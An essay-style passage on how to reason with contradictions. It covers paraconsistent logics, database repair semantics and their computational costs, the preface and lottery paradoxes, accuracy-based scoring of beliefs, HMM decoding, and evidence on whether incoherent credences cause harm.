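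Meheus's main example is the physicist Rudolf Clausius. In 1824 Sadi Carnot had proved that no heat engine is more efficient than a reversible one, assuming that heat is a substance that cannot be created or destroyed. Later experiments suggested that heat and work can turn into each other. In 1850 Clausius looked for a new proof of Carnot's theorem, reasoning from the two incompatible theories. He supposed that an engine more efficient than a reversible one existed and tried to derive a contradiction. He rejected his first proof because the contradiction followed from the two theories alone. In his second proof the contradiction depended on the supposition, so he had a reason to reject it.

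This choice makes no sense in classical logic, because inconsistent premises prove both Carnot's theorem and its negation. Meheus does not claim that Clausius knew which logic he was using, so the example is a reconstruction of his reasoning.

Someone who agrees with Harman might reply that scientists can accept classical logic and avoid pointless inferences. Meheus answers that the real danger is a conclusion that looks reasonable but follows only from using both halves of a contradiction, rather than an absurd conclusion about the Moon. Good sense alone may not expose the reasonable-looking one. Henri Poincaré had a similar worry at the 1911 Solvay conference, where he had heard physicists support the same theory sometimes with classical mechanics and sometimes with hypotheses that contradicted it. He warned that anyone can easily prove anything from two contradictory premises. Meheus's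 answer seems right for proofs that other people have to check, since those people need a standard for rejecting bad proofs.

Logics of formal inconsistency recover the lost inferences with an operator that marks a statement as free of contradiction. If P is marked, a reasoner may infer Q from "P or Q" and "not-P". The reasoner has to supply the mark, whereas an adaptive logic presumes that statements are free of contradiction.

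People can also disagree about the marks. A lawyer may call a witness unreliable, and the prosecutor may reply that the lawyer's judgement of the witness is unreliable. Coniglio and Ongaratto (2026), in *A taxonomy for controlling (in)consistency*, designed a family of logics that tolerate such disputes up to a chosen level, beyond which a contradiction entails every statement. They proved that the rules of the basic logic match its tables of values, but they did not test the logic on data.

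### Storing a contradiction and believing it

The value B in Belnap's logic means that there is support both for and against a statement, not that the statement is both true and false. When the clerks disagree about whether Ana works in Sales, one of them has made a mistake, but the machine can store both entries without identifying which is wrong.

Dialetheism is the view that some contradictions are true. Priest, its best-known defender, reads the value B in LP as "both true and false". The usual example is the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", which Turing and Wittgenstein discussed. Most logicians look for a mistake in the argument for the contradiction, or restrict the language so that nobody can state the paradox. Dialetheists accept the argument and conclude that the sentence is both true and false. They have the advantage of not needing to find a mistake, since the proposed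 diagnoses remain disputed.

Critics reply that "not-P" means that P fails to be true, so they can't understand how P and not-P could both be true. They add that a dialetheist who says "not-P" has not ruled out P, which makes it hard for dialetheists to disagree with anyone. Dialetheists answer that rejecting a statement is a different act from accepting its negation. They can therefore reject "the Moon is made of cheese" while accepting both the liar sentence and its negation.

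Dialetheists think that some contradictions are true but don't think that every statement is, so they need a logic without explosion. But someone can reject explosion without being a dialetheist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Belnap and his collaborator Alan Anderson rejected explosion as bad reasoning in general but did not believe in true contradictions. A company can therefore use Belnap's logic or LP for its records without accepting that Ana both works and doesn't work in Sales.

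### Repairing a database

Around 1978 the Canadian logicians Schotch and Jennings proposed keeping classical logic but reasoning only from consistent subsets of the premises. Database researchers use the same idea. Suppose a company has these records:

1. Ana works in Sales.
2. Ana works in Legal.
3. Ben works in Sales.

It also has two rules: nobody works in more than one department, and everyone in Sales or Legal works in Building 2. Records 1 and 2 cannot both be true under the first rule, and record 3 is not part of any conflict.

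A repair is a subset of the records that follows the rules but would break one if any of the remaining records were added. This database has two repairs, one with records 1 and 3 and the other with records 2 and 3. Record 3 alone is not a repair, because it would still follow the rules with either record 1 or record 2 added.

Researchers commonly use three policies for answering questions from the repairs:

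- The brave policy answers yes if the statement follows from at least one repair.
- AR answers yes if the statement follows from every repair.
- IAR answers yes if the statement follows from the records that all the repairs have in common.

AR stands for "ABox repair", an ABox being the part of a knowledge base that contains facts about individuals, and the I in IAR stands for "intersection". In the company's database, the only record common to both repairs is Ben's. The policies give these answers:

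| Question | Brave | AR | IAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ben work in Sales? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does Ana work in Building 2? | yes | yes | no |
| Does Ana work in Sales? | yes | no | no |
| Does Ana work in Legal? | yes | no | no |
| Does Ana work in both Sales and Legal? | no | no | no |

Here "no" means only that the policy does not confirm the statement. The brave policy confirms separately that Ana is in Sales and that she is in Legal, but not that she is in both, much as Lewis could believe two things without believing them joined by "and". Combining brave answers by hand can still bring the contradiction back. AR confirms that Ana works in Building 2 because that follows whichever department she is in. IAR does not, because it ignores both of her records. Every IAR answer is also an AR answer, and every AR answer is also a brave answer.

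### The cost of each policy

Listing all the repairs is impractical. If 20 people each have two conflicting records, as Ana does, there are 2²⁰ repairs, or about a million. With 100 such people, there are about 10³⁰. A program therefore needs a way to answer questions without checking every repair.

For the brave policy, the program searches for a set of records that is consistent with the rules and supports the answer. Finding one such set is enough, because it can be extended to a repair by adding records until any further addition would break the rules.

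IAR is also simple, because a record belongs to every repair exactly when it is in no conflict. A conflict is a set of records that breaks the rules but would satisfy them if any of its records were removed. If a record is in a conflict, the other records in that conflict are consistent, so some repair contains all of them and leaves the record out. If a record is in no conflict, adding it to a consistent set never breaks a rule, so every repair contains it. The program can therefore set aside every record in a conflict and query the rest in the ordinary way.

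AR is harder because the program can justify a "no" by finding one repair without the answer, but to justify a "yes" it must show that no such repair exists.

Researchers often study the computing time these policies require for DL-Lite, a family of languages for writing rules about large datasets, in which conflicts involve at most two records. They treat the rules and the question as fixed and analyze how the time grows with the number of records. Programs can then answer under the brave policy and IAR in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of records. Answering under AR is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would prove that P equals NP.

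The brave policy is computationally hard in some languages. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026) also considers a language called EL⊥, in which a conflict can involve many records. Answering even a simple question under the brave policy in EL⊥ is NP-complete if the rules count as part of the input.

These results describe the worst case. With a rule like "one department per person", the conflicts form a separate group for each person, so a program can settle a question about Ana by looking only at her records. Conflicts become harder to handle when they link many records.

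### Ranking the conflicting records

Users often know something that favours one record over another. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues (2025), in *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts*, built a program that lets users express this knowledge as rules. A rule can favour the newer record or the one from the more reliable source. It can also use knowledge of the subject, such as favouring "full professor" over "associate professor" because universities promote associate professors to full professor. If the company prefers newer records and Ana's Legal record is newer, only the repair with records 2 and 3 remains, and all three policies place her in Legal.

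The rules can conflict, for instance when the newer record comes from the less reliable source. The program then ranks each record above the other, which creates a circle of preferences. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of rules in their language, whether such circles can arise. Their program instead removes circles, using levels of importance that users assign to the rules. It can stop at the first level that produces a circle, or drop only the preferences that are part of one.

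They tested this on artificial university data, with between 75,000 and about two million records. The smallest dataset had 4,032 pairs of conflicting records. When they put all four of their rules on one level, stopping at the first circle ranked no pairs, while dropping the circular preferences ranked 1,510. With the rules on three levels, the two methods ranked 3,041 and 3,644 pairs respectively. Dropping the circular preferences was also faster in most cases.

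The program did not scale well to the hardest data. The largest dataset had about 3.1 million conflicts, and the program could rank its records only with the two rules about academic posts, which ranked 159 pairs. Identifying that dataset's conflicts took more than 45 hours because the researchers had added a rule that creates conflicts among ten records. Without that rule, it took at most 42 seconds. On two of the more demanding datasets, the program answered questions between 16 and more than 1,200 times more slowly than ORBITS, an earlier program. The comparison somewhat favours ORBITS because its developers had optimised it for conflicts between two records.

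A ranking usually leaves some pairs undecided, so there can be several best repairs. It can also be unclear what "best" means. For example, suppose record A conflicts with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, and the only rankings are that A is better than B and C is better than D. The repairs are {A, C} and {B, D}.

Replacing {B, D} with {A, C} seems an improvement, because for each record removed, a better one is added. A repair is globally optimal if no such replacement can improve it, so only {A, C} is globally optimal. A repair is Pareto-optimal if no replacement adds a single record that is better than every record removed. The repair {B, D} meets this weaker condition, because A is not ranked above D and C is not ranked above B.

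*Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues, 2026) presents the first program that answers questions using globally optimal repairs. This is harder than using Pareto-optimal repairs because the program has to search for a suitable repair and then search for a replacement that would improve it.

They also built the first program to compute the grounded repair, a cautious selection of records that takes much less computation. One record challenges another if the two conflict and the second is not ranked above the first. The program starts by accepting the records that nothing challenges. It then repeatedly adds any record whose challengers are all challenged by records it has already accepted. Suppose A conflicts with B and B conflicts with C, with A ranked above B and B ranked above C. The program accepts A because nothing challenges it. It then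 accepts C, because C's only challenger is B, which A challenges. IAR without a ranking would have ignored all three records.

On the test data, the grounded repair included nearly every record that methods requiring more computation could include. In one dataset of more than 75,000 records, 56,646 were in no conflict, and the grounded repair added 18,507. Taking the records common to all the best repairs added at most another 135, under any of the three definitions of "best" that the researchers tried.

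The grounded repair also settled most questions. In the small dataset with the most conflicts, it confirmed 1,500 of 1,641 possible answers. The program then checked the remaining 141 with AR, allowing ten minutes for each. With Pareto-optimal repairs, it settled all 141 and confirmed 26. With globally optimal repairs, it ran out of time on 82. Bienvenu and colleagues recommend trying Pareto-optimal repairs first and using the slower globally optimal repairs only for answers that remain open.

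The grounded repair does not depend on the question, so a company could compute it in advance and then query it with little more computation than usual. Memory was the main obstacle. With two million records and few conflicts, computing the repair took less than 50 seconds, not counting the time needed to work out which records challenge which. With more conflicts in the same number of records, the program ran out of memory on a machine with 8 gigabytes available. The data were artificial, and conflicts in real databases may follow a different pattern.

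### Which record is wrong

None of this work establishes whether Ana works in Sales or in Legal. Under AR, it follows that she works in Building 2, but this is guaranteed to be true only if one of her two records is right. A repair removes no more records than necessary, so it always keeps one of hers. If she moved to Finance in Building 5 last month, both records are out of date, but every repair still puts her in Building 2.

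IAR protects users from conflicting records, but not from a false record that nothing contradicts. If Ben has left the company and nobody has entered the change, all three policies still place him in Sales.

Rankings do use information from outside the contradiction, so they can select one of Ana's records. Whether they select the right one depends on the rule. Newer records are often better, but the newer one may be a typing error. We cannot learn from the 2025 tests how often such rules succeed, because the researchers generated the dates and sources at random. They measured the program's speed and how many pairs it could rank.

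Meheus makes the same point about adaptive logics, which locate contradictions among premises and leave people to resolve them on other grounds. Active logic, described in *On the reasoning of real-world agents*, likewise sets aside both contradictory statements so that the program can look for the cause. Clausius eventually gave up the idea that heat is a substance because the rival view agreed better with experiments. He also concluded that an engine passes on part of its heat and converts the rest into work. According to Meheus, this conclusion followed from neither of the old theories alone, so someone who had kept only one would have missed it.

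Haak and colleagues give a medical example in which the choice matters more. A patient has passed out, and a glucose monitor shows a high level while a finger-prick test shows a low one. Their rules count either level as a crisis, so under AR it follows that the patient is in a crisis, but neither that the level is high nor that it is low. The doctor needs to know which it is, because low glucose is treated with sugar and high glucose may need insulin. The only way to find out is to measure again.

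## Beliefs that are each reasonable but cannot all be true

The doctor with two conflicting glucose readings can measure again. But sometimes people know that one of their beliefs is false and can't tell which, even after checking each one as well as they can. Philosophers disagree about whether such people should change anything.

### The preface paradox

Authors often admit in a preface that their book must contain mistakes. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, quoted the mathematician R. L. Wilder, who assured the colleagues he was thanking that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein" were not their fault. Makinson thought that such admissions are often sincere, and that they lead to a paradox with three premises:

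1. The author reasonably believes each claim in the book, because each is well supported.
2. The author reasonably believes that at least one claim in the book is false, because readers found errors in the earlier books.
3. Reasonable beliefs are consistent.

If every claim in the book is true, the belief in the preface is false. The author's beliefs therefore cannot all be true, and at least one of the three premises must be rejected.

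Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. The author should then expect 300 × 0.01 = 3 errors. The probability that all the claims are true is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the author's credence in the preface should be about 0.95. These credences are coherent, and a problem arises only when we ask what the author believes outright.

Makinson tentatively answered that although each belief is reasonable, it does not follow that the whole set is. He admitted the unwelcome implication that an author who wants a reasonable set of beliefs must change some of them.

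It is hard to see which belief the author should give up. The author could give up the belief in the preface, but that means ignoring the record of past errors and withholding belief from something 95% likely. Giving up a single claim, say number 17, also restores consistency, but the other 299 claims and the preface then jointly imply that claim 17 is false, which the author has no reason to think. Makinson later changed his mind. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looks for criteria for when to keep them.

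### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg had published a similar puzzle in 1961. Siscoe's *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* presents it with a fair lottery of 1,000 tickets. The organisers have drawn the winning ticket but not announced it, so each ticket has a 0.999 probability of having lost. If that is high enough for belief, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it lost, and also to believe that one of them won.

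In the lottery, one of the 1,000 beliefs that a particular ticket lost must be false, whereas the 300 claims in the book could all be true. Each ticket found to have lost also makes the remaining tickets less likely to have lost. If 998 tickets turn out to have lost, the probability that a given one of the last two lost falls to one half. If the author rechecks 299 of the claims and all are true, the probability of the last one stays at 0.99, and the preface's claim that the book contains an error becomes improbable. Many philosophers add that the odds alone do not justify believing outright that a ticket lost, while the author has investigated every claim.

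The philosopher John Pollock treated the two cases differently because lottery tickets count against one another. He held that when equally supported beliefs conflict in this way, people should give up all of them, a principle he called collective defeat. This is plausible for the lottery. But as *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) points out, an author who followed the principle would have to give up every belief stated in the book, so Pollock applied it only to cases like the lottery. According to *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013), his distinction fails. Goodwin and Neufeld showed in 1996 that many state and provincial lotteries have independent tickets and still give rise to the paradox.

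### Refusing to join beliefs together

Both paradoxes seem to require that someone who believes many statements separately also believes them all joined by "and". Kyburg rejected that step. In his approach, set out in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), a person accepts a statement if its probability exceeds a threshold that depends on what is at stake. The person also accepts whatever follows from any single accepted statement, but not everything that follows from several together. For example, they answer "no" when asked whether ticket 1 will win, but when asked whether tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, they may say they don't know and give the probability.

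Probability gives this position some support. If one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first, so a conclusion drawn from a single believed premise never falls below the threshold for belief. A conclusion drawn from several premises can, because the premises may be less probable together than each is alone. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) shows that beliefs defined by a threshold are closed under deduction exactly when they are closed under "and", meaning that anyone who believes two statements also believes their conjunction.

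One objection is that nearly all useful arguments have more than one premise. A traveller who believes that the train leaves at noon and that the walk to the station takes an hour will want to infer that they must leave by eleven. Kyburg's rule allows this if the two beliefs together are probable enough. Suppose the critical number is 0.99. By Adams's bound, two premises with probability 0.999 guarantee a conclusion with probability at least 0.998, which is high enough, but two at 0.992 guarantee only 0.984. The traveller could then accept both premises, see that the conclusion follows, and still be unable to accept it under the rule. That is awkward, but it seems to me no worse than treating hundreds of slightly doubtful premises as if they were certain.

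### Believing only what is stable

Other philosophers still require beliefs to be consistent but change the standard for belief. In 1975 Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a statement only if it is more probable than every alternative. *Probabilistic Acceptance* objects that this rule cannot handle a lottery whose tickets all have the same chance. If one ticket is slightly more likely to win than the others, the rule can lead people to accept that it will win, however small its chance. Siscoe discusses the simpler remedy of believing only what has a credence of 1. This removes both paradoxes, but people are certain of very little, and it leaves no room for being surer of some beliefs than others.

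The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's subtler rule, explained in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025), is to believe the strongest stable statement and everything that follows from it. A statement is stable if a person's credence in it would stay above a chosen threshold, of at least one half, whatever they learned that was compatible with it. Since all the beliefs follow from one statement that could be true, they are consistent, and the person can also believe any combination of them.

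Suppose that someone's keys are in the coat (credence 0.45), the car (0.35) or the office (0.20), and that the threshold is one half. The credences in three denials exceed it:

| Statement | Credence | Lowest credence after learning that one other place is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The keys are not in the office | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| The keys are not in the car | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| The keys are not in the coat | 0.55 | 0.31 |

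A person who believed everything above the threshold would believe all three denials, and also that the keys are in one of the three places. Under Leitgeb's rule, they believe only that the keys are not in the office. If they look in the coat and find nothing, their credence in this belief falls to 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64, which is still above one half.

The rule is very demanding when there are many possibilities. In the fair lottery, someone who learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2 has a credence of only one half that ticket 1 lost, so that belief is unstable, as is the same belief about any other ticket. This may be the right result for lotteries, but the rule also makes an author's belief in each claim of the book unstable. An author who learns that exactly one of claims 1 and 2 is true has a credence of one half in claim 1. With 300 independent claims, each with a credence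 of 0.99, and any threshold from 0.5 up to just under 0.99, the strongest stable statement is that at least one claim in the book is true.

Leitgeb answers that what people believe depends on which possibilities they are distinguishing. An author who asks only whether claim 1 is true has a stable belief in it. The author's beliefs are consistent within each question, much as Lewis's were within each fragment. The drawback is that the author stops believing claim 1 when considering the book as a whole, despite having learned nothing new about the claim.

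### How many statements it takes

Some philosophers, including Peter Klein, Richard Foley and David Christensen, have instead given up the demand for consistency. Foley calls the idea that belief is credence above a threshold the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. On this view, the author should keep all 301 beliefs, because each is very probable and no way of making the set consistent would improve it.

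*Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991) accepts that people can reasonably hold inconsistent beliefs without realising it, but denies that they can reasonably hold beliefs they know to be inconsistent, as the author in the preface paradox does. A related worry is that if contradictions are acceptable, it is unclear why people can criticise one another for them, or why a witness who contradicts their own testimony should have to explain the contradiction.

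A short calculation goes a long way towards answering this. Suppose that n statements cannot all be true. At least one is then false in every possible situation, so in coherent credences their uncertainties must add up to at least 1:

u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ) ≥ 1

If n statements cannot all be true, they cannot all have credences above 1 − 1/n. At least one of them must be false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. If every credence were above 1 − 1/n, each of those probabilities would be below 1/n and their sum would be less than 1. A fair lottery with n tickets and one winner reaches this limit exactly, because each ticket has a probability of 1 − 1/n of losing.

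The highest credence that someone can coherently have in every member of an inconsistent set is 0.5 for two statements, about 0.67 for three, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for 100. A witness who makes two contradictory statements therefore cannot coherently think each is more likely true than false. Someone who believes only statements to which they give a credence above 0.99 cannot hold an inconsistent set of 100 or fewer beliefs. The contradictions that people expose in conversation usually involve a handful of statements, so they show that at least one of the statements is poorly supported. The contradiction in the preface involves 301 statements, for which the limit is about 0.997, so all of them can be strongly supported.

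The remaining objection is that the author knows their beliefs are inconsistent. How serious this is depends on what the author could do with that knowledge. As with any contradiction, the author cannot tell from the inconsistency alone which belief is wrong. They therefore have a reason to be careful about arguments that use many of the claims at once, but no reason to give up any particular claim.

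### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

If consistency is not required, something else should explain why it is unreasonable to believe both a statement and its negation. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have proposed a requirement based on accuracy. In the version in *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015), a person gains R points for each true belief, loses W points for each false one, and scores nothing for a statement they do not believe. W is at least as large as R. One set of beliefs dominates another if it scores at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. The requirement is to avoid any set of beliefs that another set dominates.

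Anyone who believes both a statement and its negation gets one right and one wrong, for a total of R − W. If W is larger than R, that total is negative, so believing neither is better in every situation. Someone who believes a statement but not a weaker one that follows from it also breaks the requirement, because swapping the first belief for the second never lowers the total and sometimes raises it.

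Larger inconsistencies can pass. A belief in p has an expected score of R × P(p) − W × (1 − P(p)), which is above zero when

P(p) > W / (R + W)

A person who believes exactly the statements that meet this condition has the highest possible expected score. If every situation has a nonzero probability, any set of beliefs that dominated theirs would have a higher expected score, so no such set exists. This holds whether or not the person's beliefs are consistent.

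With R = 1 and W = 9, for example, the threshold is 0.9. Each claim in the author's book adds 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90 to the expected score, and the belief in the preface adds about 0.51. Dropping any of these beliefs would therefore lower the author's expected score. Easwaran's fictional author, Dr. Truthlove, notices that at least one of her beliefs must be false and that at least one must be true. On this account, she may keep them all.

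Easwaran takes beliefs to be fundamental and uses probabilities only as a mathematical device for proving that nothing dominates a set of beliefs. His argument therefore does not require the author to have credences, and he does not have to explain what a credence is or why it should have an exact value.

Oddly, a person with consistent beliefs can break this requirement. Suppose that R = 2 and W = 3, and that someone believes that the keys are in the coat, the car or the office, but also believes that they are not in the coat, not in the car and not in the office. Wherever the keys are, three of these four beliefs are true and one is false, for a score of 6 − 3 = 3. A cautious person who believes only that the keys are in one of the three places scores 2. The inconsistent person scores higher wherever the keys are, so the consistent person breaks the requirement. Easwaran accepts this result,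 which disappears if W is more than twice R. But many people will see it as a reason to doubt the scoring, since the person who holds the four beliefs can easily see that one of them is false.

Avoiding domination is also a weak requirement. A person can pick any situation they have not ruled out and believe everything that is true in it. No other set of beliefs will dominate theirs, because none does as well in that situation. Someone who had never examined a whale could believe that whales have feathers and still meet the requirement. Easwaran allows that rationality may require more. Siscoe notes that the scores also treat all beliefs alike, so a true belief about a trivial matter scores as much as a true belief about an important one.

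### Choosing the likeliest states or the likeliest history

The same choice between parts and wholes comes up when a program reconstructs events that nobody saw. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between unobserved states. The probability of each state depends only on the previous one, and each state produces an observable signal. Engineers have used these models to recognise speech, and biologists have used them to find genes in DNA. Working out the states from the signals is called decoding.

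Suppose that a program tracks a person through a building with rooms A to E, using sounds from the corridor. Given the sounds, only three histories are possible:

| History | Probability |
|---|---|
| A then C | 0.30 |
| A then D | 0.25 |
| E then B | 0.45 |

At the first step, the person was in A with probability 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 and in E with probability 0.45. At the second step, B was the most likely room, with probability 0.45. Choosing the most likely room at each step therefore gives "A then B", which is impossible because no door connects the two rooms.

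| Guess | Expected number of correct rooms | Probability that the whole guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.00 | 0 |
| E then B | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 | 0.45 |
| A then C | 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85 | 0.30 |
| A then D | 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80 | 0.25 |

The impossible guess has the highest expected number of correct rooms because it always gets exactly one right, while "E then B" gets both right 45% of the time and neither right 55% of the time. The guesses are not beliefs in the author's sense, since a probability of 0.45 is too low to believe that the person was in B. But in both cases, the answers that are each best on their own cannot all be true.

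Posterior decoding picks the most likely state at each step, using the forward–backward algorithm to add up the probabilities of all the histories that pass through each state at that step. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely whole history. For each state at each step, it keeps only the most likely history that ends there. With five rooms and 100 steps, there are 5^100 conceivable histories, or about 8 × 10^69, but the algorithm needs only about 2,500 comparisons.

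Posterior decoding is the better method when each step counts by itself. If a program has to choose which room to heat at each moment, a wrong choice at one step does not make a right choice at the next less useful, and it does not matter whether a door connects the two rooms. The Viterbi algorithm suits a user who needs a history that could have happened, such as an investigator who wants to know how the person reached B. It also suits cases where one mistake makes the whole answer useless. Users who want as many correct steps as possible but cannot accept an impossible answer can choose the possible history with the most expected correct states, which here is again "E then B".

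Over many steps, even the most likely history may be very improbable, so a user who assumes it happened will usually be wrong about some part of it. The 300 claims raise a similar problem. Readers of a reference book look up one entry at a time, so the best book for them contains every claim that is probable on its own. But if an argument needs all 300 claims as premises, there is only a 5% chance that they are all true.

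## What inconsistency costs in practice

An author who believes 300 claims, and also believes that at least one of them is false, can still have coherent credences in all 301 statements. Philosophers object more to incoherent credences, which break the rules of probability, than to inconsistent beliefs like these. Their two main arguments against incoherence concern money and accuracy. Psychologists and computer scientists have also tested whether incoherent people and programs do worse.

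### The betting argument and the accuracy argument

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and also 0.6 in no rain. The betting argument treats a credence as the price a person considers fair, so this person would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for one worth £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for £1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they lose 20p whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from them for 80p and collect £1.

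Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that people who bet at their own credences are open to a Dutch book exactly when those credences are incoherent. The proof that coherent credences rule out a Dutch book is short. If the credences are coherent, the average result of any set of bets at those prices, weighted by credence, is zero. A set of bets that lost in every outcome would have a negative average, so no such set exists.

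The argument works only if a bookmaker offers both bets and a customer accepts them, but someone who has bought the first ticket can refuse the second. Losing money is also a practical problem, and it does not obviously show that anything is wrong with the beliefs themselves.

The accuracy argument uses squared error, rather than losses to a bookmaker, to score credences. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better.

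| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |

The coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5 beats 0.6 and 0.6 whatever happens. If each pair is a point on a graph, the two possible truths are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The nearest point on that line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), whose squared distance to either truth is 0.50. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either truth is 0.50 plus its squared distance to the line, 0.02, which makes 0.52. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved a version of this result for any number of statements and many other scores.

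The result does not show that coherent credences are always better than incoherent ones. Only coherent pairs with a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51 beat 0.6 and 0.6 in both outcomes. The pair 0.1 and 0.9 is coherent but scores 1.62 if it rains, about three times as bad as the incoherent pair.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, give a grimmer example. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does is coherent, while someone who is 99.9% sure that it does and 1% sure that it does not is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 100.9%. HIV does cause AIDS, so the coherent person's squared errors sum to about 1.96 and the incoherent person's to about 0.0001. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a belief like the coherent person's, and researchers estimate that its failure to provide timely treatment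 led to about 330,000 deaths.

### When a better method is less coherent

People usually form judgements by methods that each produce many of them, rather than picking credences one pair at a time. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that people with limited time and memory often have to choose between a more accurate method and a more coherent one.

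His main example is a person buying a car, who cares most about an automatic transmission, then about price, then about safety. A simple rule is to compare cars on the most important feature and look at the next one only to break a tie. A buyer who follows it will always take the cheapest automatic, even if a slightly dearer one is much safer. An obvious improvement is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of up to one star. Suppose that the buyer applies the improved rule to three automatic cars:

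| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The buyer ignores the $400 difference between A and B and picks A because it is safer. They also ignore the $800 difference between B and C and pick B. But the difference between A and C is $1,200, so they pick C, which is cheaper. Their preferences form a cycle. The simple rule never produces a cycle, but it always ranks the one-star car first. Thorstad thinks the improved rule generally leads to better purchases.

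The same thing can happen with judgements of fact. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person might go through a list of clues, such as whether each city has an airport, and stop at the first clue that favours one of them. Waiting until one city is two clues ahead gives some protection against a single misleading clue. But with three cities, it can lead the person to judge A larger than B, B larger than C and C larger than A, which cannot all be true.

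Using several methods to make decisions has a similar effect. A shopper might compare two cereals carefully, buy the better one out of habit, and compare them again only every few months. If that cereal's box gradually shrinks and its price rises in the meantime, the shopper will switch at the next comparison, although neither cereal has changed since the week before. A shopper who used one crude rule every week, such as buying the tastier cereal, would never switch without new information, but would keep buying the same cereal even after it became the worse bargain.

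This may seem to conflict with the accuracy argument, since moving any incoherent credences towards the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate. Even going halfway, from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55, lowers the score to 0.505 in both outcomes. Thorstad answers that the theorem compares finished credences and ignores how people arrive at them. To become more coherent, people have to change their methods, and a new method may produce quite different credences. Suppose that on a day when it rains, a careful method gives 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, while a crude one gives 0.1 and 0.9. The crude method is more coherent but much less accurate.

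One could object that people should use the better method and then make its results coherent. Thorstad replies that this may require much more effort or reduce accuracy. Whether it does depends on the size of the task. The car buyer could compare all three cars together in a minute, but nobody could check everything they believe. Thorstad's examples show that coherence and accuracy can conflict, and he gives plausible reasons to expect this often, but he does not measure how often it happens.

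### The search for people who lost money

A dealer could exploit the car buyer by swapping their B for A, then A for C, then C for B, charging a small fee each time. The buyer would end up with the original car and less money. Economists call such a person a money pump. Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on the subject, none of which described anyone who had been continually exploited in this way.

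They also searched for studies of preference reversals. Suppose someone would rather have lottery ticket A than ticket B, but asks $3 to sell A and $5 to sell B. A trader can sell them B for $5, give them A in exchange for B, and buy A back for $3. The person has then lost $2 and has no ticket. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether people who made such reversals lost money because of them. In one, the rate of reversals started at 33%, halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5% after the ninth. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.

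Arkes and colleagues asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one, a betting study, deserved a closer look. People in that study bet more on a combination of events than the rules of probability allow, but the bets were hypothetical. An older experiment with real payoffs had a similar result.

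They acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. Few researchers had looked, perhaps because they thought the harm was obvious. The trading experiments give some support to the view that incoherence is harmful, since people did lose money through it and became more coherent once someone took advantage of it. But the searches do show that psychologists had little basis for assuming that incoherence does much harm in ordinary life, where few people meet a trader looking for reversals.

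Arkes and colleagues also argue that sensible behaviour can break the rules of consistent choice. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple if there are two. The guest prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. This example is less convincing, because taking the last apple and taking one of two are different acts, and the guest's preferences are consistent if we describe the options that way. But that description has to include the guest's manners, which supports the argument by Arkes and colleagues that we cannot judge choices without knowing people's goals.

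Arkes and colleagues' most direct evidence about beliefs comes from Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. Berg and colleagues checked whether each person's estimates agreed with Bayes's rule (coherence) and how close they were to the medical evidence (accuracy). Arkes and colleagues report a correlation of zero between the two, and the most coherent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

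### Coherence and accuracy at the poker table

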